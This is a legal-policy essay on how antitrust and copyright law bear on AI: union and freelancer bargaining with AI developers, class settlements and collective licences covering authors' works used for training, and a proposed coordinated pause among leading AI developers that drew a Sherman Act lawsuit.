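A union that represents employees at a large AI developer might negotiate a rule that the company must employ 500 people to review sensitive conversations with its chatbot. If the rule costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but half the revenue of a rival that takes in $100 million. The large developer may come to like the rule if the rival has to follow it too.

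If the rival's employees choose the same union, the union may ask for the same rule there, and may even strike for it, but it cannot safely promise the first developer that it will. Under *Pennington*, both sides lose the antitrust exemption if the union makes that promise, even though staffing is a normal subject of bargaining and the union sincerely wants the rule everywhere.

The two situations can look the same from outside, since in both the union presents a second developer with a copy of the first one's contract. The U.S. Supreme Court said that this behavior alone does not prove a secret promise. Goldberg still feared that juries would infer one from ordinary bargaining, and more readily if they thought the union's demands were too high. Evidence of a promise would probably have to come from emails or from people who attended the talks.

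A more common clause, somewhere between a free choice and a promise, would let the developer ask for any better terms that the union later gives a competitor. The plumbers' union in Dallas had agreed to such a clause with an association of about 75 contractors. Nobody had challenged the clause itself, but the U.S. Supreme Court counted it against the union in *Connell* because it assured those contractors that no newcomer would get a better contract.

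A partnership between a union and a developer whose employees the union does not represent has less protection from antitrust law than a collective bargaining agreement. Microsoft's partnership with the AFL-CIO and OpenAI's with the building trades are examples. Offering training and discussing policy are legal. But if such a partnership included a plan to raise competitors' costs, the parties could not defend it as collective bargaining. They could still lobby together for a law that imposed the same terms on everyone, because antitrust law does not prohibit joint lobbying.

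### Nonunion firms and a data center site

The nonunion electrician who cannot get work at The Barn, in Michigan, has a much harder case than the nonunion plumbers in Dallas, despite their apparent similarity, because of a rule specific to construction. Section 8(e) of the National Labor Relations Act generally bans agreements in which an employer promises a union not to do business with another company. But Congress added an exception, called the construction proviso, for agreements about work at a building site, because it was concerned about friction between union and nonunion crews who work side by side.

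The plumbers in Dallas relied on this proviso, which seemed to cover them because Connell was a construction company and the agreement concerned work at building sites. The Court found that Congress had meant something narrower. The union had no bargaining relationship with Connell, and the agreement was not limited to any particular site or to places where union members were working. It also left Connell free to hire nonunion firms for every other trade, so it would not have kept union and nonunion crews apart. In *Woelke & Romero Framing v. NLRB* (1982), the Court confirmed that the proviso protects a clause negotiated as part of a real bargaining relationship, even if the clause is not limited to sites where both union and nonunion crews are working.

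An ordinary agreement for one data center is therefore probably safe, because the contractors bargain with the building trades unions whose members they employ, and the restriction applies to work at the site. The Barn seems to fit this description, since its contractors will build under a standing national agreement with the unions. The electrician's employer could sue, but it would have to explain why Congress's exception doesn't apply.

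Labor's antitrust exemption is less certain to apply when the customer makes the promise. Suppose an AI developer promised the building trades that it would use only union contractors at every data center it commissions. The developer is not obviously in the construction industry, and it does not bargain with electricians over their wages. In *Larry Muko Inc v. Southwestern Pennsylvania Building and Construction Trades Council* (1979), a contractor complained that the restaurant chain Long John Silver's had agreed with local building unions to use union contractors. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a jury could find the arrangement outside the exemption. The contractor eventually lost because the arrangement did not restrain competition unreasonably. But the chain's promise affected only a small part of the construction market, and the same promise from a company that builds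 a large share of a region's new projects would affect more.

The construction proviso also does not cover work done away from the site, so it would not protect contractors who agreed not to install electrical rooms assembled in a nonunion factory. The unions would have to argue that they were preserving work their members had always done. If they made such an agreement with a group of favored local factories, it would come close to the one that the electricians' union made in New York.

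### Freelancers who bargain with a developer

Suppose 200 freelance illustrators draw pictures that an AI developer uses to train a model. The developer pays $40 a drawing, and the illustrators jointly refuse to continue for less than $60. Because they are not employees, the National Labor Relations Act does not give them a right to bargain collectively. Antitrust law may treat their joint refusal as price-fixing by 200 small businesses.

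The closest recent precedent favors independent contractors who act together over pay. Jockeys in Puerto Rico refused to race for three days in 2016 because they earned about a fifth as much per ride as jockeys on the mainland. A trial judge held them liable under antitrust law, partly because they were independent contractors. In 2022 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed that decision. It held that it did not matter whether the jockeys were employees, because the dispute was about pay for their labor.

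The FTC took the same position in a January 2025 statement, noting that the Clayton Act protects "any person or persons" and that Congress defined labor disputes broadly in 1932. Congress excluded independent contractors from the National Labor Relations Act in 1947, but never from the antitrust exemption. The illustrators should not rely too heavily on the statement, because it does not bind courts or stop a developer from suing. The FTC's two Republican members voted against it, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the same month.

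The illustrators' argument would be much weaker if the developer wanted to license drawings that the illustrators had already made and still owned. In 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to exempt fishermen from antitrust law when they bargained together over the price of their catch, because they were selling fish and not their labor. The same reasoning could apply to finished drawings, even though they took labor to produce. In *American Medical Association v. United States* (1943), the Court similarly held that doctors' professional associations were not in a dispute about terms of employment when they tried to obstruct a group health plan.

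Staff illustrators might be able to help freelancers. In a case about bandleaders, the Supreme Court let a musicians' union regulate independent contractors who competed with its members for jobs or wages. A union of staff illustrators at a magazine could argue that it needs to set a minimum fee for freelancers because cheap freelance work undercuts its members' pay. This argument would work for commissioned drawings, but a developer that licenses existing drawings may not employ any illustrators whose pay needs protecting.

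European law is somewhat more generous. In *Albany* (1999) the EU's Court of Justice exempted collective agreements between employers and workers that aim to improve working conditions. In *FNV Kunsten* (2014) it held that the exemption did not cover a Dutch agreement on minimum fees for freelance musicians who filled in for orchestra members, because the freelancers counted as businesses. The agreement would be exempt if they were "false self-employed", meaning their position was really like an employee's.

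The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, widened this opening in its 2022 guidelines. The guidelines treat some people who work alone as comparable to employees, including those who earn at least half of their work income from one client. The Commission also said that it would not act against collective agreements that authors and performers make under the EU's copyright directive, which entitles them to fair payment when they license their work. European illustrators may therefore be able to bargain over finished drawings too, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

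Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want to go further. They argue that competition drives the price of information toward zero because copying it costs almost nothing. Whoever can gather and process information on a large scale then captures most of its value, leaving others little reason to produce more. They therefore want journalists, researchers, artists and even ordinary users to pool their rights in organizations that negotiate with AI developers. Because these organizations might break antitrust law, Vincent and colleagues ask the FTC and the Justice Department to clarify the rules or create safe harbors, meaning kinds of conduct that officials promise not to challenge.

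A safe harbor would let the two publishers in the earlier example refuse the developer together. The labor exemption does not cover them, because they are companies selling licences.

A safe harbor could also let a coalition raise the price of training data too far, and a small developer might be less able to pay than Google. High licence fees could then protect the largest AI companies from competition, although Vincent and colleagues expect pooled bargaining to prevent a concentration of power among AI companies. Limiting the safe harbor to individual creators and small publishers would reduce this danger, as would requiring the coalition to offer every developer the same terms.

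### Whom the limits protect

In the alleged coal agreement, the union dropped its opposition to machines that would put many miners out of work. A coal company brought the antitrust case, complaining about the wages it had to pay; the miners who stood to lose their jobs did not sue. The legal concern was that the large companies would take over the market from the small ones. Mechanization was not an antitrust violation, however many miners it displaced.

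The other plaintiffs who tested the limits of union agreements were also businesses: equipment manufacturers, a grocery chain, building contractors and theatrical agents. Their suits can help customers by keeping prices down, but help workers only incidentally, for example when a firm that a union tried to exclude stays open and keeps its staff.

Even a union may be unable to sue under antitrust law. In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), carpenters' unions complained that an association of contractors had pressed builders to hire nonunion firms. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the unions could not sue for antitrust damages, partly because they were neither customers nor competitors in the allegedly restrained market. An office worker who loses her job to software that runs in a union-built data center is in an even weaker position, because she neither buys nor sells construction.

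In his dissent in *Brown*, Justice Stevens argued that employees deserve the protection of antitrust law when their employers join together and directly harm them, and that the Court's earlier decisions did not make the Labor Board their only recourse. One could extend his reasoning to people outside the bargaining unit. The Ninth Circuit reads *Pennington* to mean that the parties to one bargaining relationship may not control the wages or working conditions of people they do not represent. If a union helped an employer eliminate another group's jobs in return for a raise, that group might argue that the same principle should protect it.

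Goldberg and Breyer make the main argument on the other side, which is that judges and juries know little about labor relations, and antitrust suits would force them to decide which union demands are good for the economy. One judge wrote in a separate opinion in *Muko* that courts should presume labor activity is outside the antitrust laws unless it is clearly not the kind of conduct labor law already regulates.

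The history of the hatters and the machinists supports this caution. Judges who worried about the harm that unions did to outsiders used the Sherman Act mainly against unions. If outsiders could sue over any agreement that took work from them, nonunion contractors and AI companies could sue as well as clerks, and companies can better afford to. An AI company could, for instance, challenge the actors' contract because the actors' protections take work from its programmers.

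The purpose of antitrust law poses another difficulty. In *Connell* the U.S. Supreme Court called competition based on efficiency a positive value that the antitrust laws should protect. If software does a clerk's work more cheaply, her employer saves money and its customers may pay less. A judge who ruled for the clerk would have to treat these savings as a harm, though antitrust law normally treats them as a benefit.

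Stevens's concern is easier to accommodate. When employers agree not to hire one another's workers, they stop competing for those workers' labor, and antitrust law already recognizes the resulting harm to workers. A court could limit the exemption to employers who have formally joined together to bargain, which would have allowed the Colorado claim to proceed. That limit would not stop AI from replacing workers, but it would help some of those replaced find another job.

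Antitrust law does leave displaced workers free to protest. In the 1930s, members of the New Negro Alliance picketed a grocery store to press it to hire Black workers. They were not its employees, and no union had signed anything on their behalf. According to the FTC, the U.S. Supreme Court still treated the picketing as a labor dispute and the picketers as people with an interest in it. Office workers who picketed a company over its plans to replace them with AI could claim that they too have an interest in a labor dispute, even if the company already had an agreement with another union.

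## Settlements and licences that cover authors who never signed

Unlike most office workers who lose their jobs to AI, novelists and photographers own something AI developers need to buy, because copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. But others may make that decision for them. A publisher may hold the right under an old contract, or a court may approve a settlement that covers everyone whose books a company copied. In some European countries, an organization can license the work of authors who never joined it.

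### Publishers that license without asking

AI developers signed more than 79 licensing agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to a British Film Institute study cited in Wolters Kluwer's two-part legal blog post *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Whether a publisher needed its authors' permission depended on the rights they had granted it in their contracts.

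Under American copyright law a newspaper owns what its staff write, so it can license their articles. A journal can do the same if its authors assign their copyright to it. A novelist usually keeps her copyright and gives the publisher exclusive rights to certain formats. The contract normally also lets the publisher sell other rights, such as translation or audio, and says how the two will share the money. If those rights cover electronic databases, or any media invented later, the publisher can argue that they include AI training. If she granted only the right to publish the work as a book and reserved everything else, the publisher needs her permission to license it for training.

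American courts have sometimes read old contracts in authors' favor. In 2001 a federal judge in New York refused to stop a company from selling e-books of novels by Kurt Vonnegut and William Styron, although Random House had the right to publish them "in book form". The same year, in *New York Times v. Tasini*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that publishers needed freelancers' permission to put their articles into electronic databases. Publishers reacted by asking for electronic rights in new contracts, so a writer who signed in 1985 may have more control over AI training than one who signed in 2015.

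In 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that it would give Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of more than $10 million. Many of its authors learned of the deal from the news. The company said it would pay authors royalties under their existing contracts, but journals rarely pay royalties for articles.

In November 2024 HarperCollins, News Corp's book publisher, confirmed that it was asking some authors for permission to license their older books to an AI company for training. The company would pay $5,000 a title for a three-year licence, split equally between the author and the publisher. Authors could not negotiate the price, but the deal excluded the books of anyone who refused or did not answer.

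Musicians have a similar complaint about record companies. In June 2026, Nordic performers' organizations said that labels and technology companies were making AI deals behind closed doors without them, and demanded collective agreements, according to Sanganee (2026, *Nordisk kunstnerfront*).

### How a settlement binds people who stayed away

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. For someone whose claim is worth $3,000, this is often the only practical way to sue, because a lawyer would cost more than she could win. Class actions also solve the problem of the 140 small publishers, none of whom could afford to object alone. But a settlement can end the claims of people who have never heard of the case.

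The people who negotiate a class settlement may not protect the authors who never signed. The defendant wants to end as many claims as it can for as little money as possible. The lawyers for the class usually earn a fee only if the case succeeds, so they may prefer a cheap settlement now to a risky trial. In class actions for money, the federal rules therefore require the organizers to notify the members and let them opt out of the class and keep their own claims. A judge must also find that the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate".

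The members must also have adequate representation, meaning that the people who sue or settle for them share their interests and defend them competently. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a settlement for people exposed to asbestos. Those already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those still healthy wanted a fund that would last for decades, so the same representatives could not bargain for both groups.

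After *Tasini*, freelance writers and the database companies agreed on a settlement of up to $18 million, which paid the most for articles with a registered copyright. Unregistered articles accounted for more than 99% of the claims, and the settlement would have cut payments for them first if total claims exceeded the limit. In 2011 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the settlement because writers who had only unregistered articles needed their own representatives.

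### The Google Books settlement

Google began scanning library books in 2004 so that people could search them and read short excerpts. It scanned more than 12 million, and did not ask permission from the owners of the millions still in copyright. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. After years of talks, the two sides agreed to a settlement that would have let Google sell subscriptions to the whole collection, sell access to single books and place advertisements on their pages.

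Google would have paid the owners 63% of the revenue, plus at least $60 for each book it had already scanned. It would have needed permission to show a book still in print, but it could have shown an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. A new registry, initially funded by Google, would have collected the owners' money and looked for missing owners.

In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), federal judge Denny Chin refused to approve the settlement, mainly because of how it would affect class members who did nothing. In most class actions, a silent member loses a claim for damages over something that has already happened. Under this settlement, she would also have licensed Google to sell her book in the future. Chin did not fault the notice, as the organizers had sent more than 1.26 million individual notices in 36 languages. He also thought the payments were reasonable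 and the digital library was valuable.

Chin thought this went well beyond the lawsuit, which was about excerpts. The two sides were using a case about past copying to set up a business, and Google's lawyer acknowledged that the company would not have tried to defend selling entire books without permission.

He also found that the settlement's negotiators had not adequately represented everyone in the class. Academic authors told him that they wanted as many people as possible to read their work, while the organizations behind the suit wanted to maximize profits. Owners who never came forward were in the worst position. The parties had little reason to look for them, because Google would have more books to sell if fewer owners opted out.

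One woman from Texas wrote to the court about *Dust and Snow*, a memoir her grandfather had published himself in 1988. He had since died, and his three daughters owned the copyright. She expected Google would fail to find the publisher and treat the book as having no owner, although the family knew who owned it.

Google's competitors were not parties to the settlement either. Amazon and Microsoft objected that only Google would have permission to sell unclaimed books. A rival that copied the same books would have risked heavy damages. Chin agreed that the settlement would give Google a de facto monopoly over these books, and thought Congress should decide who looks after them. He suggested that the parties revise the settlement to cover only copyright owners who opted in.

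Google had a fair reply to some of this. Owners could have withdrawn their books at any time, a right that members of other class actions don't have, and Google would have had 30 days to remove them. After rejecting the settlement, Chin ruled in 2013 that scanning the books and showing excerpts was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. Without the settlement, authors who would have been glad of $60 and a share of the sales got nothing from the suit, and readers lost easy access to millions of old books.

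### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* ended in a much narrower settlement. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, and the lawyers for both sides drew up a list of 482,460 of them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies. In return, the owners of the listed books released their claims over past copying. They did not license future training, and they kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's models and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onward.

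| | Google Books, rejected in 2011 | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works covered | Millions, many with owners nobody had found | 482,460 on a fixed list |
| What a silent owner gave up | Past claims, and control over digital sales of out-of-print books until she objected | Past claims over listed works |
| Payment | At least $60 a book already scanned, plus 63% of revenue | About $3,000 a work |
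| Individual notices | More than 1.26 million sent | 594,945 sent, 506,194 delivered |
| Opt-outs | About 6,800 | 350 on time |

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled every objection. Notices reached possible owners of 99.5% of the listed works. Some authors thought $3,000 a work was too little, since the law allows up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. The court answered that $3,000 is four times the usual minimum of $750, and that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing.

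Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by 16 April. This is better evidence of agreement than a low number of opt-outs, because filing a claim takes some effort. But a publisher may have filed a claim without the author's knowledge, and according to Writer Beware, a co-owner whom the administrator cannot reach forfeits her share. The claim rate is therefore limited evidence of how many authors agreed.

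Nobody had claimed the remaining 41,970 works. Even after subtracting the 1,802 works whose owners opted out, roughly 40,000 are left whose owners gave up their past claims for nothing. The other members benefit, because the fund is divided only among claimed works. After fees and expenses, each claimed work should get about $3,127, compared with about $2,866 if the owners of all the works still in the settlement had come forward. Claimants therefore gain roughly $260 a work and have no financial reason to find the missing owners.

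The judge protected absent members most effectively by limiting the lawyers' fees. Class counsel first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million, and she awarded about $101.5 million. Her cut to the second request alone is worth about $195 for each claimed work. Two law firms that she excluded from the award have appealed, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

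According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, whom the judge refused to hear because they had no standing. Many of them wanted to be included, but their books had failed to qualify, often because nobody had registered the copyright in time.

They remain free to sue, and Authors Alliance expects some of them to do so, but this freedom is of little use to an author whose book is unregistered. American law generally limits her to her actual losses and the infringer's profits, which may be hard to prove for one pirated copy, and she has to pay her own lawyer. Leaving the owners of the weakest claims out of the class avoided the conflict that defeated the freelancers' settlement, but it also meant that no one in the case had to bargain for them.

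### Dividing the money between authors and publishers

An author and a publisher who both hold rights in a book share one payment. If their contract is still in force, each gets half by default. If the author has recovered her rights, she gets the full payment. Educational works have no default split, and the shares follow the contract. Writer Beware traces the half share to a common contract clause that divides money recovered in copyright suits between author and publisher.

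Many authors resent publishers receiving half of the payment. Bloomsbury, which publishes 14,087 of the listed titles, could collect about $21 million. One author complained online that her first publisher would receive half the payment for the two books it had registered, though its failure to register three others had cost her $4,500 by her own count. But a reader whose relative is an author pointed out to Writer Beware that half is a far larger share than authors usually earn in royalties.

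The judge approved the arrangement. Claimants could rely on their contract instead of the default, and a court-appointed special master would make the final decision in any disagreement. Two objectors said that the process left out authors' agents and that the special master would favor publishers. The judge replied that she had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts. Her reply answers the charge of bias but doesn't explain why half is the right default. She probably had little choice, since she could hardly rewrite the contracts behind nearly half a million books.

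The default also matters because disputes are hard for authors to pursue. According to PayAuthors (2026), a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, a textbook authors' association that is not a party to the case told the judge in an October 2026 letter that some publishers were claiming 85% to 95% of the payment for a textbook. It said that many authors had missed the first email about disputes, no longer had their contracts and could not afford a lawyer. The court had not ruled on these allegations when the letter was reported. If a publisher claims 90% of $3,127, the author is left with about $313, which could be less than the cost of an hour of legal advice.

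The administrator sent notices on 13 November about the works it was ready to pay for, gave claimants until 20 November to dispute the division, and expected to start paying the following week, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. An author who disputed it missed the first round of payments but stayed eligible for later ones.

### Extended collective licences

Chin thought that lawmakers should decide when a private organization may license the books of people who have not agreed. Nordic lawmakers had made that decision for radio music half a century earlier. Axhamn (2025) explains in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* that broadcasters had agreements with music organizations but could not check whether every song they played belonged to a member. They played the songs anyway, which was illegal when the owner was not a member.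 The organizations promised to cover any claims for damages, but could not protect the broadcasters from criminal penalties.

The broadcasters asked for a law that would let them play any song for a fee. Lawmakers thought this went too far, because composers would have lost the right to refuse. They chose an extended collective licence instead: a licence that a representative organization negotiates and that also covers nonmembers unless they opt out. It works as follows:

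1. An organization that represents many of the authors in a field negotiates a licence with a user, such as a broadcaster or a school. Either side can walk away.
2. In some cases the organization must first get government approval. In Denmark it applies to the Ministry of Culture.
3. The law extends the licence to similar works by authors who are not members.
4. The organization must treat those authors as it treats its members when it shares out the money.
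5. An author who doesn't want to take part can forbid the use of her work.

A union with exclusive representation also binds nonmembers, and some governments extend labor agreements to whole industries. Workers usually can't opt out of those terms and keep their jobs, whereas an author can refuse the licence and still sell her books.

Since 2019, European Union law has let countries use such systems only in well-defined areas where asking each owner would be too burdensome, and only if the licensing organization is sufficiently representative. Sweden requires the organization to represent a majority of the authors in the relevant field whose works are used in the country. The Danish press's licensing organization covers 99% of the country's news industry, according to an opinion article by its head in the Taipei Times (2025). Such broad representation is harder to achieve in fields where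 most creators work alone and belong to no organization.

Axhamn recommends the licensing model for AI training because developers need millions of works and can't negotiate for each, while authors would keep some control and get paid. He warns that it depends on organizations that both authors and users trust. The Nordic countries built theirs up over decades, and other countries may not have them.

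### Denmark's approval and Spain's retreat

On 8 December 2025, Denmark approved the first extended licence for AI, to be run by Tekst & Node, an organization that licenses the copying of books, articles and sheet music. According to the approval letter, Kulturministeriet's *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven* (2025), the licence covers copying works into AI tools for use in primary schools, for administration in educational institutions, or for internal use in workplaces. A teacher could paste a chapter of a Danish novel into a chatbot and ask for a reading exercise. The school would have paid for this right, and the licence would cover the novel even if its author had never joined Tekst & Node.

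The approval covers only works by rightsholders based in Denmark and lasts until December 2029. Tekst & Node may use it only while representing a substantial share of the relevant rightsholders. The approval does not cover a company that wants to train a model on Danish literature and sell the model to the public.

An author who wants to keep her work out of text and data mining (automated analysis) may have to refuse twice, as Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. Once she has reserved it, Tekst & Node can license the same use on her behalf, so she must also forbid that.

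If an author makes neither refusal, companies may mine her work for free wherever the exception applies. If she makes only the first, schools and firms with a licence may still use her work, but under fixed terms, and she is owed a share of the payment. An author who is willing to sell her work but not give it away should therefore make only the first refusal, though this is not obvious without a lawyer.

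The first refusal may also fail in practice. There is no standard way to express it, and many web crawlers ignore the signals that exist, according to Wolters Kluwer's post. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright owners, reports that an expert group wants Denmark to push for an opt-in rule if the problems remain at the end of 2026.

Buyers also risk paying for uses that need no permission. In *Licensing works for AI* (2026), Viveca Still, a legal adviser at Finland's Ministry of Finance, asks whether Nordic organizations comply with EU law when their licences cover such uses. If a school pays for copying that the law already allows, taxpayers lose money in a negotiation where only the school represented them.

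In November 2024 Spain's government published a draft decree for extended licences designed for generative AI. Authors' organizations strongly opposed it, and the government withdrew it two months later. It promised to start talks between the parties, according to SAA, a European association of audiovisual authors' societies. The opposition suggests that such a licence may not represent authors' wishes, since some of the people it was meant to pay helped stop it.

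### Whether silence is consent

The freedom to leave is a good defence of these arrangements only if authors who object know about the deal. The EU's highest court once took this requirement very seriously.

A 2012 French law put out-of-print books into a public database. If an author did not object within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions of the book. The law protected authors by giving them equal representation with publishers in the society and ensuring that an author received no less than the publisher. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, still challenged it.

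In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if she actually learns how someone plans to use her work and how she can stop it. France had advertised its database of out-of-print books in the press and online, but the court found this insufficient because an author who missed the campaign had no chance to decide whether to object. The court also refused to presume that every author of an out-of-print book would want it republished. It objected, too, that an author who changed her mind had to get the publisher's agreement or prove that she alone held the rights.

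Sweden and several other countries worried that the ruling threatened their own licences, so they proposed the provision that became part of EU law in 2019. According to Axhamn, it requires effective publicity from a reasonable time before anyone uses the works, but not individual notice to each author. A notice on the organization's website should generally suffice. But an author who has never looked at the website knows no more than the French authors did. The provision is consistent with the judgment, because the court had said that France could not create an exception missing from EU law, and EU lawmakers then added one.

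Even good individual notice can miss a lot, as the Anthropic case shows. Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*, heard of the settlement from a friend on 10 February 2026, one day after the deadline to opt out. She speaks Spanish and said that no Spanish translation of the notice was available. She then had a stroke and could not submit her opt-out request until the end of March. The judge accepted her request and one from her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, who had never received a notice. Both have since sued Anthropic with other authors who opted out.

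The judge was stricter with Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who did not try to opt out until 30 June although the administrator had mailed him notices in December, March and April. The distinction seems right, but it helps only people who eventually find out and ask, so it does nothing for an heir who doesn't know she owns a copyright.

Whether a licence is opt-in or opt-out can greatly change whom it covers. Suppose a developer wants to license the books of 1,000 authors, of whom 600 would accept the terms and 400 would not. Notices reach 70% of each group, and half of those who receive one fill in the form to opt in or out. An opt-out rule would cover 860 authors, 260 of them against their wishes, because only 140 of the unwilling authors would opt out. An opt-in rule would cover nobody unwillingly, but only 210 of the willing authors would join, and the other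 390 would get no money.

Neither an opt-in nor an opt-out rule shows what silent authors want, so the default should depend on which mistake does more harm. An opt-out rule is reasonable when the deal only settles a small claim over past copying, because a silent author loses money she would probably never have sued for. If the deal licenses future use, she loses control of her work, and the people who benefit have little reason to tell her. An opt-out rule is then much harder to justify, unless the use is as limited as a school exercise and somebody holds her share of the fee for her.

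### Withdrawing a work from a trained model

An author who learns of a broadcasting licence late can still stop the next broadcast, and Google could have taken a book off its website, but a book is harder to remove from a trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers slightly with each passage of text, and no separate part of the model contains a particular book. The reliable way to remove the book's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model.

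The Spanish draft would have required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of the author's refusal. The second part of *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* says the draft did not explain how they could do this with a model that was already on sale. A developer could delete its copy of the work, leave the work out of the next model's training data and block answers that repeat long passages from it. Blocking is imperfect because models sometimes reproduce memorized text, which a Munich court has found can infringe copyright.

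One objector in *Bartz* wanted the court to order Anthropic to delete its models, but the judge said this went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic said that none of the pirated files were in the training data for any model it had released commercially.

An opt-out from AI training is most useful before training begins. A licence could require the developer to announce each training run several months ahead and accept refusals until it starts. Authors who refused later would be paid for the use of their work in the existing model and left out of the next one. This rule would not help authors who never heard of the licence, and if their work was included by mistake, the effects would last as long as the model did.

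### Pools that authors choose to join

In a voluntary pool, an organization licenses only the works of authors who have authorized it. The Swedish music society STIM announced an AI licence of this kind in September 2025, and the Copyright Clearance Center offers one in the United States. The Express Tribune reported that British organizations for authors and publishers presented theirs as an alternative to a government plan that would have let developers use works unless the owners opted out.

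Joining a pool is a broader kind of consent than accepting an offer like the one from HarperCollins, whose authors knew the price and the length of the licence before they agreed. Members of a pool let the organization choose the customers and the terms, perhaps for years, so they need a vote in it or an easy way to leave. In exchange, they don't have to read every offer and may get a better price than they could alone, although creators who bargain together can face antitrust risks.

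Pools leave out creators who don't know about them, and small, independent creators are the least likely to join. A developer that buys a pool's licence still can't be sure that the licence covers everything in its data. Licences from collecting organizations for AI training remain rare in the EU. A developer that believes it may train for free, or that can deal directly with a few large publishers, has little reason to pay a pool.

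In Norway the state paid instead, providing 45 million kroner so that the National Library could train open language models on newspapers under an agreement with the licensing organization Kopinor. The first models appeared in August 2026. Kopinor and the library have also negotiated an agreement for books. But the government's 2027 budget contains no money for it, according to Kopinor's *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), an article that Kopinor's director wrote with representatives of publishers and nonfiction writers.

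## Agreements among AI developers to slow down or share information

Antitrust law can stop authors from bargaining together with an AI developer, and it can also stop developers from making agreements with one another, even to prevent a disaster. In 2026 the largest developers began to talk publicly about slowing down together. A coordinated pause would affect more outsiders than any licence or building contract, and those outsiders would disagree about whether they wanted it.

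### From an open letter to a lawsuit

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026) says in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none of them could be confident that the others would stop too.

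The Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, returned to the idea in June 2026 in an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. According to Felstead, the institute expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. They would have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. The institute saw little use in a pause by one company, because another would take the lead.

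In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that work, including the means to pause it, but they did not ask for a pause. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

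On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for limits on the speed of AI progress. Within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Amodei wanted each developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also wanted the leading developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with help from democratic governments, and he hoped for some agreement with China. He thought rival governments could most easily agree to ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, and that a "speed limit"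 on self-improving AI would be much harder to negotiate.

By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to publish data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed about how to measure that speed, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that they also disagreed about the threshold at which to slow down. No signed agreement appears to exist.

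### Outsiders on both sides

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of all paying subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

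According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway.

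Executives can praise the same essay without promising one another anything, and two of the defendants still could not agree in December on when to slow down. The weeks of private talks may be stronger evidence of an agreement, but the complaint contains no emails or minutes from them.

It is also unclear whether four subscribers can speak for the rest. Many people who pay for a chatbot may prefer slower progress to a higher risk of disaster. They could opt out of a class that seeks damages, but an injunction against coordination would still affect them.

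Smaller developers could gain or lose from a pause, depending on who has to obey it. If only the four leading developers stop, the others can catch up. The Anthropic Institute worried that the least cautious developers might then gain the most. If the terms spread further, perhaps because cloud companies refuse to host models that have not passed the pact's tests, small developers would have to pay for tests they had no part in designing.

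Some companies make open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model if it later fails a test, so a pact that required every signatory to be able to withdraw a model would exclude these companies no matter how careful they were.

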